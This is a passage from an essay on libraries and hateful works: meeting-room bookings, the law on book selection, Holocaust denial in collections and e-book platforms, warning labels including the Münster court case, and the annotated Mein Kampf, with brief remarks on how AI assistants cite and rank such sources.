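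The Action Council of ALA's Social Responsibilities Round Table, a group on the association's left, agreed with parts of both positions. The SRRT Action Council (2018) called the new wording unnecessary, because the general rule against excluding speakers for their views already covered hate groups, and thought that naming them resembled inviting them. But it refused to support a ban. It listed American laws against subversion that governments had used mainly against the left, and predicted that a ban on hate groups would soon extend to Black Lives Matter and Students for Justice in Palestine, and that far-right groups would use it to pose as defenders of free speech. It preferred that librarians attend hate groups' meetings, argue with the speakers and join the pickets outside.

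On 16 August the council withdrew the text. According to American Libraries (2018), 140 of the 146 members who voted were in favour. The council approved a new version in January 2019 and amended it in June 2025.

The American Library Association's current *Meeting Rooms* still bars publicly funded libraries that open their rooms to the public from excluding groups for the ideas they support. Hate groups therefore have about the same access as under the withdrawn text, but ALA no longer names them. It acknowledges that some groups' lawful activities "can cause fear and discomfort" for users and staff, and tells libraries to enforce rules against harassment. The 2018 episode comes close to an experiment in which only the wording changes. The wording alone was enough to make many members feel that their association had taken the wrong side.

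### Two bookings in Toronto

In July 2017 a group rented a room at Toronto Public Library's Richview branch for a memorial to Barbara Kulaszka. She was a lawyer whose clients had included the leader of the Heritage Front, a defunct white supremacist group (Global News, *Toronto library reviewing policies after controversial event sparks outrage*). Hundreds of people asked the library to cancel the event. The city librarian, Vickery Bowles, wrote in *Update on Last Evening's Event at Richview Library* (2017) that most of them thought the library was endorsing the organisers' extreme white nationalist views by upholding the booking. Bowles let the event go ahead. Staff spoke to the organisers beforehand, and a staff member attended with a plan for closing the meeting if anyone used hate speech. About twenty people came and held a memorial service.

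In a comment below the statement, one reader said they had "never presumed" that the library endorsed the organisers, but were very disappointed that it had allowed the event on its premises. An assurance that access is not endorsement did not address this reader's objection.

The mayor asked for a review, and in December 2017 the library's board adopted a stricter policy. The library could now refuse a booking if it reasonably believed that the purpose was likely to promote discrimination, contempt or hatred, or that the booking would have that effect. *"No-Platforming" should have No Place in a Public Library* (Centre for Free Expression, 2018) warned that the policy was likely to quash debate and exclude minority voices. A reply a month later, *Toronto Public Library Committed to Intellectual Freedom* (Centre for Free Expression, 2018), pointed out that the library would still have approved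 the memorial under the new rules. In a later letter to the city, Toronto Public Library (2021) explained that it judges the purpose of a booking rather than the group that makes it.

A harder case soon arose under the new policy. A group called Radical Feminists Unite booked space at the Palmerston branch for a talk on 29 October 2019 by Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer who opposed the federal law against discrimination based on gender identity. The main dispute was over whether her views were hateful. Elliot, Hernandez and Leung (2019) objected in *Stop Hate Speech from Being Spread at the Toronto Public Library* that she had publicly called trans women a danger to other women and wanted them kept out of women's bathrooms and prisons. The organisers described the event as "an educational and open discussion" of gender identity and the law.

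Bowles approved the room rental. Toronto Public Library's *Community Space Rental at Palmerston* (2019) lists her reasons: the event's stated purpose complied with the policy, no court had convicted Murphy of hate speech, the organisers had agreed by contract to follow the rules, and renting out a room did not imply endorsement. In *City Librarian Statement on Upcoming Third-Party Room Rental Event*, Bowles added that Twitter could ban Murphy because it was a private company, but a public library had a duty to protect free speech.

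The mayor and the library workers' union condemned the decision, and Pride Toronto called it a betrayal, according to Now Toronto. The library counted about 458 emails, 389 of which supported the decision. But by then more than 6,300 people had signed the writers' petition, while about 950 had signed one supporting the library. Several hundred people protested on the night of the event, some by reading aloud from books by trans authors. Staff and police locked the front doors with some protesters still inside, according to Xtra's *Meghan Murphy and the Toronto Public Library*.

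York University librarians and archivists' *Open letter to the Toronto Public Library Board and the City Librarian* (2019) accepted the policy but argued that Bowles had misapplied it by not consulting the trans community about the likely harm. The objection had merit, because the policy covers a booking's effects as well as its purpose, and neither an organiser's description of an event nor a speaker's clean criminal record is good evidence of the event's effects. Consultation would have supplied some good evidence, but it could not have settled the matter alone, because a group with the final say on what promotes contempt for it could veto its critics.

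### Why rooms trouble people more than books

If endorsement were the main worry, people should object more to a hateful book in the library than to a hateful group meeting there. A librarian chooses and buys the book, whereas the group chooses the library, usually pays for the room, and only has to meet the library's booking rules. ALA nevertheless treats the two alike, stating that libraries endorse neither the opinions in their books nor those of groups that use their rooms.

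So there are probably other reasons why people are more uncomfortable with libraries lending rooms than lending books. One is that the person who books a room has already decided what will happen there, whereas a reader may borrow *Mein Kampf* to refute it, to write an essay or to admire it, and the library needn't know which. The Toronto petitioners feared that a room would give a speaker an audience and a place to mobilise it against marginalised people. They were objecting to the library helping the speaker, which it could do without approving of the speaker's cause.

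A speaker event is also harder to avoid than a book. A trans teenager who comes to the library to do homework may have to share it with a crowd arriving to hear a speaker say that trans women are men. HxLibraries' *Speaker Controversies, Library Spaces and the "Right to the City"* argues that librarians have discussed disputes over speakers almost entirely in terms of free speech and need to consider the library as a physical space as well.

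Some critics of the bookings do object that they imply endorsement, or something near it. Edwards (2020), in *Becoming a Librarian Amidst a Professional Identity Crisis*, reports the suspicion that organisers choose public libraries to make a speaker seem more legitimate. This could work even if the library disclaims approval, because a poster with the library's address will reach people who never see the disclaimer. Having a book on a library shelf gives its author much less publicity.

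The blogger redlibrarian (2020) objects that when a library rents out a room, it is a landlord making a private exchange, and that libraries use the language of democracy to disguise this. If so, the library endorses its tenants no more than any other landlord does. But it also loses its best excuse, since a landlord who takes money from a white nationalist group can't easily claim to be serving the public's right to know.

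### Whose speech is a library's collection?

American law also treats rooms and books differently. When a public library opens its rooms to outside groups, it creates what courts call a designated public forum, a space for other people's speech, and it may not exclude speakers because of their views. But a government speaking for itself can choose its message. A city can put up posters against smoking without putting up others in favour. If a library's selection of books is the government's own speech, officials can remove a book because they dislike its ideas, and readers can't use the First Amendment to stop them.

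The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). A school board on Long Island had removed nine books, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, from its school libraries. Five justices allowed the students' lawsuit to continue, but no opinion won a majority. Justice William Brennan, writing for a plurality, wrote that a board may not remove books simply because it dislikes the ideas in them. His opinion dealt only with removal, so it set no general rule for choosing which books to buy.

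In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required libraries receiving certain federal funds to filter their internet access. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a plurality that librarians must have wide discretion to judge content when they build a collection, and that they don't collect books to give authors a forum. He did not say that the collection was the government's own speech.

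In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), judges on the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi treated a public library's choice of books as a form of expression. Officials in a rural Texas county had removed 17 books from the public libraries, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan for teenagers, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste* and several picture books about flatulence. Residents sued to get them back. By ten votes to seven, the court held that the right to receive information does not let readers challenge a library's removal of books, since they can still buy a book or borrow it elsewhere. In the lead opinion, Judge Kyle Duncan gave a second reason, that a public library's choices are government speech. He compared a library to a museum or the editor of an anthology, who expresses something by choosing among other people's works.

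In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands in those three states but is not law elsewhere. Other courts have disagreed with the second reason. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Iowa rejected the government-speech argument for school libraries. It said that a good school library might hold Plato, Marx and *Mein Kampf*, and that if these were all the state's speech, the state would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". A federal judge in Florida also rejected the argument in August 2025.

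On Duncan's view, the government speaks by choosing books, but its message could simply be that these books are worth having. The hospital librarian gives the same modest approval to the book of quack cures. So a librarian could accept the government-speech view and still truthfully say that the library doesn't agree with Hitler. The Iowa court's joke works only if shelving a book means agreeing with it, which Duncan's view doesn't require.

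The claim that access is not endorsement depends on librarians choosing books for reasons other than agreement, so it becomes harder to make once officials remove books for the opinions in them. If a county removes the books whose ideas it dislikes, readers can fairly assume that it doesn't much dislike the ideas in the rest. Suppose it removed a history of the Klan and kept a Klansman's memoir. A Black resident would then have good reason to think the county approved of the memoir, and a disclaimer in the collection policy would not be very believable. Officials who want to be free to remove books for this reason should expect people to hold them responsible for the opinions in the books that remain.

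### A working test

These cases suggest four questions to ask about anyone who provides hateful material:

1. Would they do the same for people whose views they reject?
2. Can outsiders see a reason for providing it other than agreement?
3. Have they added anything that people don't need in order to find, read or understand it?
4. Would a well-informed member of the group under attack still take it as approval?

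Fairfax's 25 copies of *Mein Kampf* do well on all of these questions. The library also lends books by Hitler's enemies, students and historians have obvious uses for the book, and the library doesn't praise it. The "Recommended reading" sign fails the third question, and so does ALA's sentence about hate groups, which LaRue himself said created no new right. The village library with one Holocaust denial book among six war histories fails the second unless the librarian can explain the choice, and Llano County would struggle with the first.

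The fourth question checks the other three, because people who run an institution tend to overestimate how obvious their good intentions are. "Well-informed" matters because someone who has seen only a headline may be wrong about what the library did. "Member of the group under attack" also matters, because members may know things about the library's past that its staff have forgotten.

Toronto's library would probably pass the first three questions for both bookings, but people who knew the facts disagreed about the fourth. An AI assistant asked what the *Protocols* is can pass by explaining that it is a forgery. The third question is much harder to pass for an assistant that writes a new version, because it has supplied every word and its maker may also be legally liable for the text.

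Providing something without endorsing it can still be wrong. A clerk who gave a list of refugees' home addresses to anyone who asked, without comment and on equal terms, might not be endorsing anything, but would still be doing something terrible.

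## How do libraries decide which extremist works to hold?

Librarians usually choose works under a written selection policy approved by their governing board. The American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* (2018) gives public libraries a model list of criteria, including cost, reviews, readers' requests, objectivity, historical authenticity and the author's authority. A work does not have to meet all of them.

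A book of Holocaust denial, which claims that the Nazis did not murder some six million Jews, fails the policy's criteria of authority, objectivity and historical accuracy. But the policy also lists "importance as a document of the times" and the representation of important movements. A librarian could buy the book on either ground, so two librarians could conscientiously follow the same policy and reach opposite decisions.

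For university libraries, ALA puts more weight on accuracy, depth and the needs of courses and research. A university library may need dozens of Holocaust denial books if its historians study antisemitism and want to know what deniers wrote and when. A town library with one shelf on the Second World War probably has no readers who need such books.

Librarians can't read every book before buying it, so they rely on reviews. ALA suggests *Booklist* and *Publishers Weekly* for public libraries and *Choice* for academic ones. *Holocaust Denial Literature Twenty Years Later* (Drobnicki, 2014) reports that the standard journals seldom review Holocaust denial books, so a librarian who buys from reviews may never have to decide whether to buy one.

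A policy should also cover how the library handles objections. Under the American Library Association's *Statement of Policy*, the section on reconsideration sets the procedure for complaints from any person or group. ALA supplies a sample complaint form, a sample letter to the complainant, and advice on reconsideration committees. The complainant then gets an answer, and the library has to defend the book by its own criteria rather than improvise an argument.

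### Selecting and censoring

Lester Asheim's *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953) is the classic attempt to distinguish choosing books from censoring them. Asheim imagined a reader who can't get James Joyce's *Ulysses* because customs officers kept it out of the country, a pressure group forced it out of the library, or the librarian decided not to buy it. Most people would call the customs officers and the pressure group censors. Asheim asked why the librarian shouldn't be called one too, since the reader goes without the book in every case.

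Asheim looked at four standards that librarians use: the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers, and the customs of the time and community. Censors use the same standards, and people tend to find a book insincere or badly written when they dislike its ideas. So Asheim distinguished selectors from censors by how they apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. The selector judges the whole book by its contents, with an intelligent adult reader in mind. The censor picks out offensive passages, inquires into the author's politics or private life, and worries about the weakest reader. Asheim also considered it censorship when a librarian rejects a book to avoid trouble.

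Nobody can see a motive, and people deceive themselves about their own. Asheim knew this, and thought we have to check what people say against what they do. One way is to see whether a librarian who rejects a denial book for inaccuracy also rejects inaccurate books about diets. A librarian who answered a survey by Drobnicki in 2012 was at least consistent in saying that books with historical errors should be removed, because "We remove books that mention Pluto as a planet".

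Holocaust denial also tests Asheim's distinction between selection and censorship, because his four standards don't include factual accuracy. His examples were mostly novels and poems. A denial book's central claim is false, so even a selector who reads all of it as generously as she can won't find any history worth keeping, and she can reject it without becoming a censor. The book may still be worth keeping as evidence of what antisemites believe and how they argue, though that reason fits poorly with Asheim's insistence on judging a book by what it has to say. His distinction is still useful for checking whether librarians decide honestly, but it doesn't settle whether they should hold a particular book.

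### Should a library buy Holocaust denial?

John Swan and Noel Peattie debated librarians' duties towards falsehood in a 1989 book. Farrugia quotes its argument for access, that librarians' cause is "in a very practical sense, not truth but freedom" and that readers should sort truths from untruths for themselves. This is a good reason not to hide a denial book from a reader who asks for it, but a weaker reason for every library to own one, since readers can also judge the deniers' claims from a history that sets them out and answers them.

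Wolkoff (1996), in *The Problem of Holocaust Denial Literature in Libraries*, opposed suppressing denial literature, arguing that it has much to teach about the past and present "simply because it exists". That is a good argument for at least one library to keep each denial book, but it applies to every book, so it doesn't help a town library choose which ones to buy.

Drobnicki, in *Holocaust denial and libraries* (1999), gave a more specific reason. Students and teachers could use some denial books as primary sources, as they might use the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, to see bigotry at first hand. He admitted that fighting to include such books leaves "a terrible taste in one's mouth". His reason usefully limits how many a library should hold, because a class needs only one or two. A class may not even need a book, since two librarians at Central Michigan University used denial websites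 to teach students how to evaluate sources.

Farrugia would rather librarians took no view on whether deniers are right, since few have the expertise to refute them. This seems a mistake. Librarians can't check the evidence that smoking causes cancer themselves, but they can find out what people who have checked it concluded, and helping readers do the same is a large part of their job.

In *Holocaust-denial literature in public libraries*, Drobnicki, Goldman and colleagues (1995) asked librarians what they would do with such literature. In autumn 1992 they surveyed directors, assistant directors and adult-services librarians in suburban Nassau County, New York, and received 72 replies. Drobnicki repeated the survey in December 2012, soon after a hurricane damaged libraries and librarians' homes, and only 23 people completed it.

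| | 1992 (72 replies) | 2012 (23 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Collections should present all sides of every issue | 89% | 87% |
| A library may acquire works of doubtful accuracy | 48% | 61% |
| Would acquire Holocaust-denial works | 46% | 61% |
| Would keep them on open shelves | 96% | 82% |
| Would class them with Holocaust history | 69% | 73% |
| Find them more offensive than other controversial works | 41% | 57% |

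Librarians were almost evenly split in 1992, when 44 per cent said they would not acquire Holocaust denial works. Drobnicki and colleagues nevertheless concluded that librarians would acquire them "regardless of outside pressures", which those figures don't support. The share who said yes later rose to 61 per cent, but that was 14 people out of 23, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Librarians' practice also differed from what they said. When Drobnicki searched the county's catalogues for five well-known denial works, he found only one. This may not have been deliberate. In 2012, 83 per cent of the librarians said that readers never or very rarely asked for such books, and the usual journals don't review them.

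Among librarians willing to buy Holocaust denial works, the share who called balance of viewpoint a very important reason fell from 58 per cent in 1992 to 36 per cent in 2012. Balance is a poor reason to buy these works because "denial isn't a perspective", as Matthew Good, a middle-school librarian in Pennsylvania, put it in Jewish Insider's *A panel at national conference for librarians raises questions* (2022). The perspectives he teaches are those of perpetrators, bystanders and Jews in different parts of Europe.

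ALA took a similar position in 2022, after Nancy Pearl remarked that her library in Tulsa had needed Holocaust denial books. Its spokesperson, Shawnda Hines, told Jewish Insider that Holocaust denial was disinformation and that collecting it was therefore inconsistent with professional practice. She made an exception for research and academic libraries that keep such texts so that people can study disinformation. Her statement fits ALA's guidance on accuracy, although the Library Bill of Rights has no rule against disinformation.

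Kathy Bloomfield, president of the Association of Jewish Libraries, accepted that researchers need Holocaust-denial books, but asked whether librarians would even consider stocking works that called another minority's suffering a hoax. Asheim's distinction between selection and censorship needs the same check for consistency.

Nora Pelizzari of the National Coalition Against Censorship was more worried about who gets to define misinformation. She told School Library Journal that some people would apply the word to anything about growing up transgender, although she too declined to say that libraries should stock Holocaust denial. Her worry is a good reason for librarians to say which claim is false and how they know. They can easily do that for a book that denies the Holocaust, but someone who wants a transgender teenager's memoir removed as misinformation will find it much harder.

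### History or antisemitism?

A library that buys a Holocaust denial book still has to decide where to shelve it. *Controversial Materials in the Jewish Library* (Grunberger, 1986) describes a complaint by Morton Weinfeld, a professor at McGill University. The Library of Congress, whose classification many other libraries use, had given a denial book by an engineering professor the same class number as a respected history by Lucy Dawidowicz, even though it classified evolution and creationism separately. Weinfeld thought that grouping pseudo-history with history lent the pseudo-history credibility.

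Subject headings could mislead readers too. A 1983 book argued that the Jews said to have died in the Holocaust had really disappeared into Soviet territory. Cataloguers filed it under headings such as "Jews—Europe, Eastern—History", so readers searching the catalogue could not tell from the headings that it was Holocaust denial.

In 1995 and 1996 the Library of Congress created a classification number for works of Holocaust denial and an adjacent one for works about it. The editors of the Dewey system, which most American public libraries use, added a number for denial in 2003. But books catalogued earlier keep their old numbers unless a library changes them. In a 2012 study that Drobnicki summarises, Debra Spidal looked up five well-known denial works in the catalogues of large research libraries. She found 62 per cent of the holdings still classed with Holocaust histories and 36 per cent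 under the subject heading for denial. The Nassau County librarians were evenly split on whether libraries should have to update old numbers.

Giving Holocaust denial its own classification number seems better than shelving it under antisemitism, as some librarians would. The antisemitism label is accurate, and it keeps the books away from a student browsing for a history of Auschwitz. But a separate number classifies each book by what it claims, which its author could hardly dispute, and under the Library of Congress's arrangement, anyone looking for a denial book will find the replies to it nearby.

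### The Hoopla affair

In late January 2022 Jason Homer, who runs the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, began looking through the e-books his library offered from a company called Hoopla. He was shocked to find works that his library would never have bought in print, according to GBH, a Boston broadcaster. More than 8,000 public libraries in the United States and Canada used Hoopla. Instead of choosing e-books one by one, a subscribing library lets readers borrow anything in Hoopla's catalogue that it hasn't blocked, and pays up to $4.99 per loan.

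Other librarians found the same thing. According to Library Journal's *Holocaust Denial Materials and Other Fascist Content Removed from Library Ebook Platforms*, Hoopla carried Holocaust denial, a sympathetic biography of Hitler and a new translation of a book by a Nazi officer, and all of them came up in searches alongside ordinary non-fiction. Alison Macrina, director of the advocacy group Library Freedom Project, searched for disputed subjects such as feminism and homosexuality. She told GBH that every search turned up disinformation within the first few results.

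On 22 February her group and Library Futures published a joint statement demanding "full accountability for how these materials were selected" and more openness in future. They wrote that the books "do not belong in a popular public library collection" (Price (2022), *Library Freedom Project Calls on OverDrive, Hoopla to Deplatform Holocaust Denial Materials*, reprints the demand). Hoopla removed the books within 48 hours.

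Jeff Jankowski, Hoopla's founder, apologised to customers in a letter on 25 February. Flury (2022) forwarded the letter to librarians in Michigan in *A message from Jeff Jankowski*. Jankowski called the books inaccurate and sources of propaganda. They had come from five of Hoopla's more than 18,000 publishers and had got past both human and automatic checks. He had "no regrets" about removing them, but he also wrote that libraries had always had to avoid "a culture of censorship", and he reminded librarians that they could block titles themselves.

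Jankowski gave Library Journal a different account. He said the books had arrived through an aggregator, a firm that supplies many publishers' titles in bulk, and Hoopla "didn't even realize" it was carrying them. If so, the human checkers seem to have missed these books or never reviewed them.

Some people thought the removal was censorship. In the comments on Library Journal's report, one reader asked how it differed from parents' campaigns against sexual content in books for teenagers, and predicted that censoring one book would lead to censoring more. Another asked how anyone could argue against odious ideas without understanding them. Someone else replied that libraries can and do remove misinformation. Macrina answered that free speech depends on who is really at risk of being silenced, and that in 2022 this meant queer people, Black people and other people of colour. She may have been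 right about the risk, but her test would make a poor rule, because people on every side of a dispute over books tend to believe they are the ones under threat.

OverDrive, a rival company, had also offered libraries the book by the Nazi officer. Its head, Steve Potash, said he would not have removed it, although the supplier then did. No reader had seen the book on OverDrive, because books there normally reach readers only after a librarian selects them, and no librarian had selected this one. Readers could borrow it from the other service, where librarians didn't choose the titles.

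The removal has some marks of censorship by Asheim's standard. Hoopla acted under public pressure, withdrew the books from every library at once, and probably didn't read them all in two days. But librarians had never evaluated these books, so removing them was more like making a late, hurried selection decision than overturning one.

When nobody selects the books, the catalogue fills with whatever suppliers send, and the search engine determines which of them readers see. Readers may still assume that a librarian chose them. It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of ALA thought that Hoopla should give libraries the tools to choose, but that local librarians shared some of the responsibility. Homer complained that he and his colleagues didn't know how Hoopla chose its books.

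Mandy Pethick, a librarian in Innisfil, Ontario, thought some of the titles on Hoopla probably counted as criminal hate propaganda in Canada. Hoopla told her it couldn't guarantee that such titles wouldn't appear again. Her library cancelled the service, so its readers lost everything else on Hoopla as well.

### Keeping a work but limiting who sees it

A library can also hold a work and restrict access to it. Campaigners in Britain have asked university libraries to move Holocaust denial books from the open shelves to the stacks, according to History News Network. Historians could still request them, and a student looking for a textbook wouldn't come across them. But somebody then has to decide who may see the books and on what grounds, a problem Grunberger raised in 1986. In 2012, none of the public librarians of Nassau County favoured closed stacks for denial works.

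New Zealand has applied a similar arrangement to a whole country. In March 2019 a gunman posted a manifesto online and then murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The country's chief censor banned the manifesto, making it a crime to possess or share it, but researchers and journalists could apply for a permit. Permits suit this text better than they would suit a denial book, because the main danger is that an admirer will copy the attack, and most people can understand what happened without reading the killer's own words. The drawback is that an official decides whose research qualifies.

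In 2015 the British Library turned down a large archive of Taliban newspapers, poems, maps, radio broadcasts, laws and edicts. Three researchers who had lived in Afghanistan had gathered the material, and their project aimed to translate all two to three million words into English. Members of the British Library sat on the project's advisory board, according to infoDOCKET's *British Library Rejects Taliban Trove Fearing Terror Laws* (2015). The library acknowledged the archive's research value but said that some of the material might breach the Terrorism Act.

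Shaheed Fatima, writing in Just Security (2015), found the decision unsurprising and blamed the law more than the library. British law makes it an offence to possess information likely to help a terrorist, or to give people access to publications that encourage terrorism if the provider intends that effect or is reckless about it. The library would probably have had a defence, but it had no way to ask prosecutors in advance, and checking so much text would have been expensive.

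*The British Library Did Not Need to Self-Censor*, a reply in Just Security, called the chance of prosecution negligible. Britain had never banned the Afghan Taliban as a terrorist organisation, and the collectors said the archive contained no bomb recipes. The library could have placed any doubtful documents on "special reserve" and let researchers read the rest.

Asheim did not blame librarians for decisions that the law required, but here the law did not clearly require the library to refuse the archive. The archive's representatives also said that the library had reviewed only a catalogue of titles. If they were right, the library rejected millions of words for fear of what a small part of the archive might contain, which comes close to what Asheim called censorship.

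### Sources an assistant can find and cite

Many AI assistants search the web and cite pages in their answers. Their developers have to decide separately whether the search can reach a Holocaust-denial site at all (inclusion), how high the site should rank (prominence), and how the assistant should describe it (classification). Hoopla got all three wrong, because it added the books without noticing, showed them near the top of its search results and presented them as ordinary non-fiction. A developer who finds a denial site ranked too high can solve the problem by ranking it lower or describing it properly, without deleting it from the index.

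When a student asks an assistant how many people the Nazis killed at Auschwitz, the assistant should cite historians and has no reason to add a denial site for balance. If the student then asks what deniers say about Auschwitz, a denial text is relevant evidence, and the assistant can cite it as long as it identifies the text as Holocaust denial. If the developer had removed every such site, the assistant would have to rely on other people's summaries, and a content moderator trying to trace a slogan to its source might not find it.

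A librarian normally has to put a book in one place for all readers. An assistant can rank the same page last for one question and first for another, so its developer has less need to choose between hiding a work and displaying it. But a web index is more like Hoopla's catalogue than a town library's shelves, because it includes millions of pages that nobody chose. People who see a citation may well assume that somebody vetted the source. Developers could reduce that problem by publishing their criteria for excluding or demoting sources and giving people a way to challenge those decisions.

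## Should a hateful work carry a warning?

A library that shelves a Holocaust denial book under the number for denial has already told readers what kind of book it is. Some readers also want a warning on the cover. The American Library Association has opposed such warnings since July 1951. The dispute over labelling began a few months earlier with communist publications, which many Americans then regarded as extremist. A patriotic society's chapter in Montclair, New Jersey, pressed libraries to label these publications and lend them only to people who signed an application.

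The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems*, which its council adopted in its current form in May 2025, accepts labels that help people find things. A coloured dot on a reference book, a "mystery" sticker and a Dewey number are neutral aids that readers can ignore. ALA rejects what it calls prejudicial labels, which rest on a value judgement about a work's content, language or themes, or about its author, and are meant to influence what readers think or to keep them away. ALA considers this a form of censorship and says even well-meant labels can have the same effect.

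ALA opposes such warnings mainly because people have a right to form their own opinions of what they read. A librarian who applies a warning assumes that she knows what is suitable for other people and that they need her guidance. ALA's earlier *Labeling Systems* put this more strongly, describing labelling meant to prejudice readers as "a censor's tool".

The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, last updated in 2019, adds that people in any community disagree about what is offensive. It therefore rules out even the label "contains mild violence" in a catalogue record. It does let libraries put book reviews in the catalogue, as long as they don't choose the reviews by viewpoint. A library could include a scathing review of *Mein Kampf* beside the book's entry, but it could not label the book "hateful" itself.

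A review has a named author who gives reasons, and another review can disagree with it. Readers will take a warning sticker, which gives no reasons, as the library's official verdict.

ALA's reasons against warning labels apply much better to labels that give opinions than to labels that state facts. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a book is offensive, but not about whether the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery. A catalogue note saying that much of the text comes from Joly's satire would describe the book's origin, as a museum label might state that a painting is a copy. ALA's policy doesn't discuss such notes, but it probably allows them because they make no value judgement. A librarian who added one only to put readers off would still be breaking the rule.

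### Two books in Münster

In 2024, after complaints, the public library in Münster, in western Germany, put a relatively mild warning in two of its roughly 350,000 works. The note said, in German, that this was "a work with disputed content" and that the library was providing the copy for the sake of freedom from censorship and freedom of opinion and information. According to the German library magazine BuB (2025), one of the books denies that astronauts landed on the moon and that atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its author asked the city's administrative court for an urgent order to remove the note.

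The court refused on 11 April 2025. It held that the note fell within the library's educational mission and did not violate the author's basic rights, as BuB's *Vom Bildungsauftrag gedeckt* reported. The judges relied on a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court that public bodies may criticise a citizen's opinions if the criticism is balanced and detached.

On 8 July the higher administrative court reversed that decision and ordered the library to remove the note. *Wenn die Bibliothek mitredet* (von Bernuth, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. German judges have long allowed people to demand that a public authority undo a continuing, unlawful infringement of their rights. The court therefore had to decide whether the note infringed the author's rights and, if so, whether any law permitted the infringement.

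The author's case had a weakness on the first point, because the German constitution protects opinions, however foolish, but not factual claims that are proven false. He therefore had no right to deny the bombing of Hiroshima. But the note applied to the whole book, including its opinions. The court held that the note cast those opinions in a bad light, especially as hundreds of thousands of other works carried no note, and that it might deter readers. It treated this as an indirect interference with the author's freedom of expression, even though the library hadn't stopped anyone from publishing or reading the opinions. It also found that the note affected his press freedom and his right to protect his personality and reputation.

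The court compared the case with *Macatė v. Lithuania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023. That case concerned a children's book of fairy tales, two of them about same-sex couples. The publisher, a state university, had labelled the book as possibly harmful to readers under 14. The comparison is generous to the Münster author, since the fairy tales contained no lies about history. But it also shows what can happen when public bodies are allowed to mark books as suspect, and why ALA doesn't trust good intentions.

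On the second point, the court looked to the law of North Rhine-Westphalia, one of the German states that regulate public libraries by statute. The law gives libraries the task of providing unhindered access to information and lets them choose their stock independently. The court read this independence as covering the selection of books and probably their arrangement, but not negative comments on books the library already holds. It added that the library could lawfully have declined to stock the book on factual and professional grounds. According to BuB, the judges wrote that readers are mature citizens who should be able to form an opinion without being steered, a view very close to ALA's.

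BuB also called the decision final, but it is final only in the urgent proceedings. The court made a quick, provisional assessment, and its order lasts until the full case is decided. In January 2026 von Bernuth wrote that it was unclear whether the full case would go ahead. Two later pieces in a German library journal, Rösch's *Neutralität* (2026) and Oßwald and Wiesenmüller's editorial *Themenschwerpunkt „Literatur und Daten in Gefahr“* (2026), mention the order but no later ruling.

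### Is a note milder than leaving the book out?

Several German lawyers found the result contradictory. Hilbert (2025), a law professor at the University of Münster, argued in a case note that if a library may refuse or remove a book, it should also be allowed to take the milder step of keeping it and adding a note. He also doubted that the note was negative at all, and thought the court had given too little evidence that it was.

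Von Bernuth replies that a note differs from exclusion in kind, not just in degree. Exclusion limits where people can find a book, while a note changes how they see it. Many authors might rather be missing from one library than have a public authority disparage their work.

That is plausible for authors, but for most readers a note is clearly milder than not buying the book. Someone who wants the Münster book can borrow it, read the note in five seconds and ignore it. If the library had never bought the book, the same reader would have to find it elsewhere. The ruling may also reduce access, because a librarian who is not allowed to comment on a dubious book has a new reason to reject it instead of stocking it without a note.

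The note was still poor, because it left out what was disputed and who disputed it. The word "disputed" also gave the work too much credit, since historians don't disagree about whether the United States bombed Hiroshima. A reader who knew nothing about the subject could have thought that historians did disagree.

A more specific note might have said only that the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and that the book denies this. The author would have had less to complain about, since the constitution doesn't protect that denial. But the library would still have needed a law allowing it to comment, and von Bernuth advises public libraries to be careful with any notes on content until legislators pass one. He thinks even such a law would be constitutionally doubtful.

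Rösch, who defends neutrality as a professional ideal, prefers to put right-wing populist books in context by holding works that take other views of the same subject and running events that examine the ideas critically. He thinks libraries can't certify statements as true, though they may exclude publishers that fact-checkers have clearly shown to spread disinformation. Providing context this way leaves the book itself unmarked and would satisfy ALA. But a reader who borrows only the populist book doesn't get the other views with it.

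The case raises the wider question of whether libraries should only provide access or also guide readers. In *Curation or Censorship?*, Pranke (2025) put this question to librarians at IFLA's world congress.

### Hitler with 3,500 notes

The critical edition of *Mein Kampf* puts the context inside the book. After the war the Bavarian state held Hitler's copyright and used it to prevent new German editions. The copyright expired at the end of 2015, and in January 2016 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published the text in two volumes totaling nearly 2,000 pages, with more than 3,500 notes.

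The editors print their commentary around Hitler's text. They trace his sources, correct his account of his own life and describe what his regime later did. For example, Hitler wrote that he joined his party as member number seven, but his number was 555, on a list that started at 501 to make the party look bigger. A cover warning that the book contains falsehoods would be true, but readers would have to guess that this was one of them.

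In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler noted that a Frankfurt newspaper kept calling the *Protocols* a forgery, and declared this the best proof that the text was genuine. Someone who reasons like that will take any warning as a further sign that the book is right. A note that identifies the sources the forger copied gives less committed readers something they can check for themselves.

The institute first printed 4,000 copies of the edition, priced at 59 euros, and sold about 85,000 within a year. It reported that the buyers were mainly teachers and people interested in politics and history, rather than right-wing extremists. The institute had an obvious interest in that finding, and sales figures can't show what readers concluded. But extremists who wanted only Hitler's words had little reason to buy the edition, because the text was free online.

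Some people opposed the edition regardless of its notes. Charlotte Knobloch, the head of Munich's Jewish community, who survived the Nazi period in hiding as a child, feared it would spread Hitler's ideas. The literary scholar Jeremy Adler argued that absolute evil cannot be edited. The Bavarian government had promised the project 500,000 euros but withdrew its support in 2013, after Holocaust survivors protested. But Josef Schuster, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, thought the edition could help teachers explain Nazism.

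The objection has some force, because scholars usually give this much attention to authors they admire, and a two-volume edition looks like an honour. But the commentary contradicts Hitler on almost every page. Unlike the Münster note, it also has named authors, addresses specific claims and cites evidence, so a reader who disagrees can look up the sources.

The bigger drawback is the amount of work. A team of historians worked on one book for years, and no library could do the same for every hateful book it owns.

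### Do warnings change what people believe?

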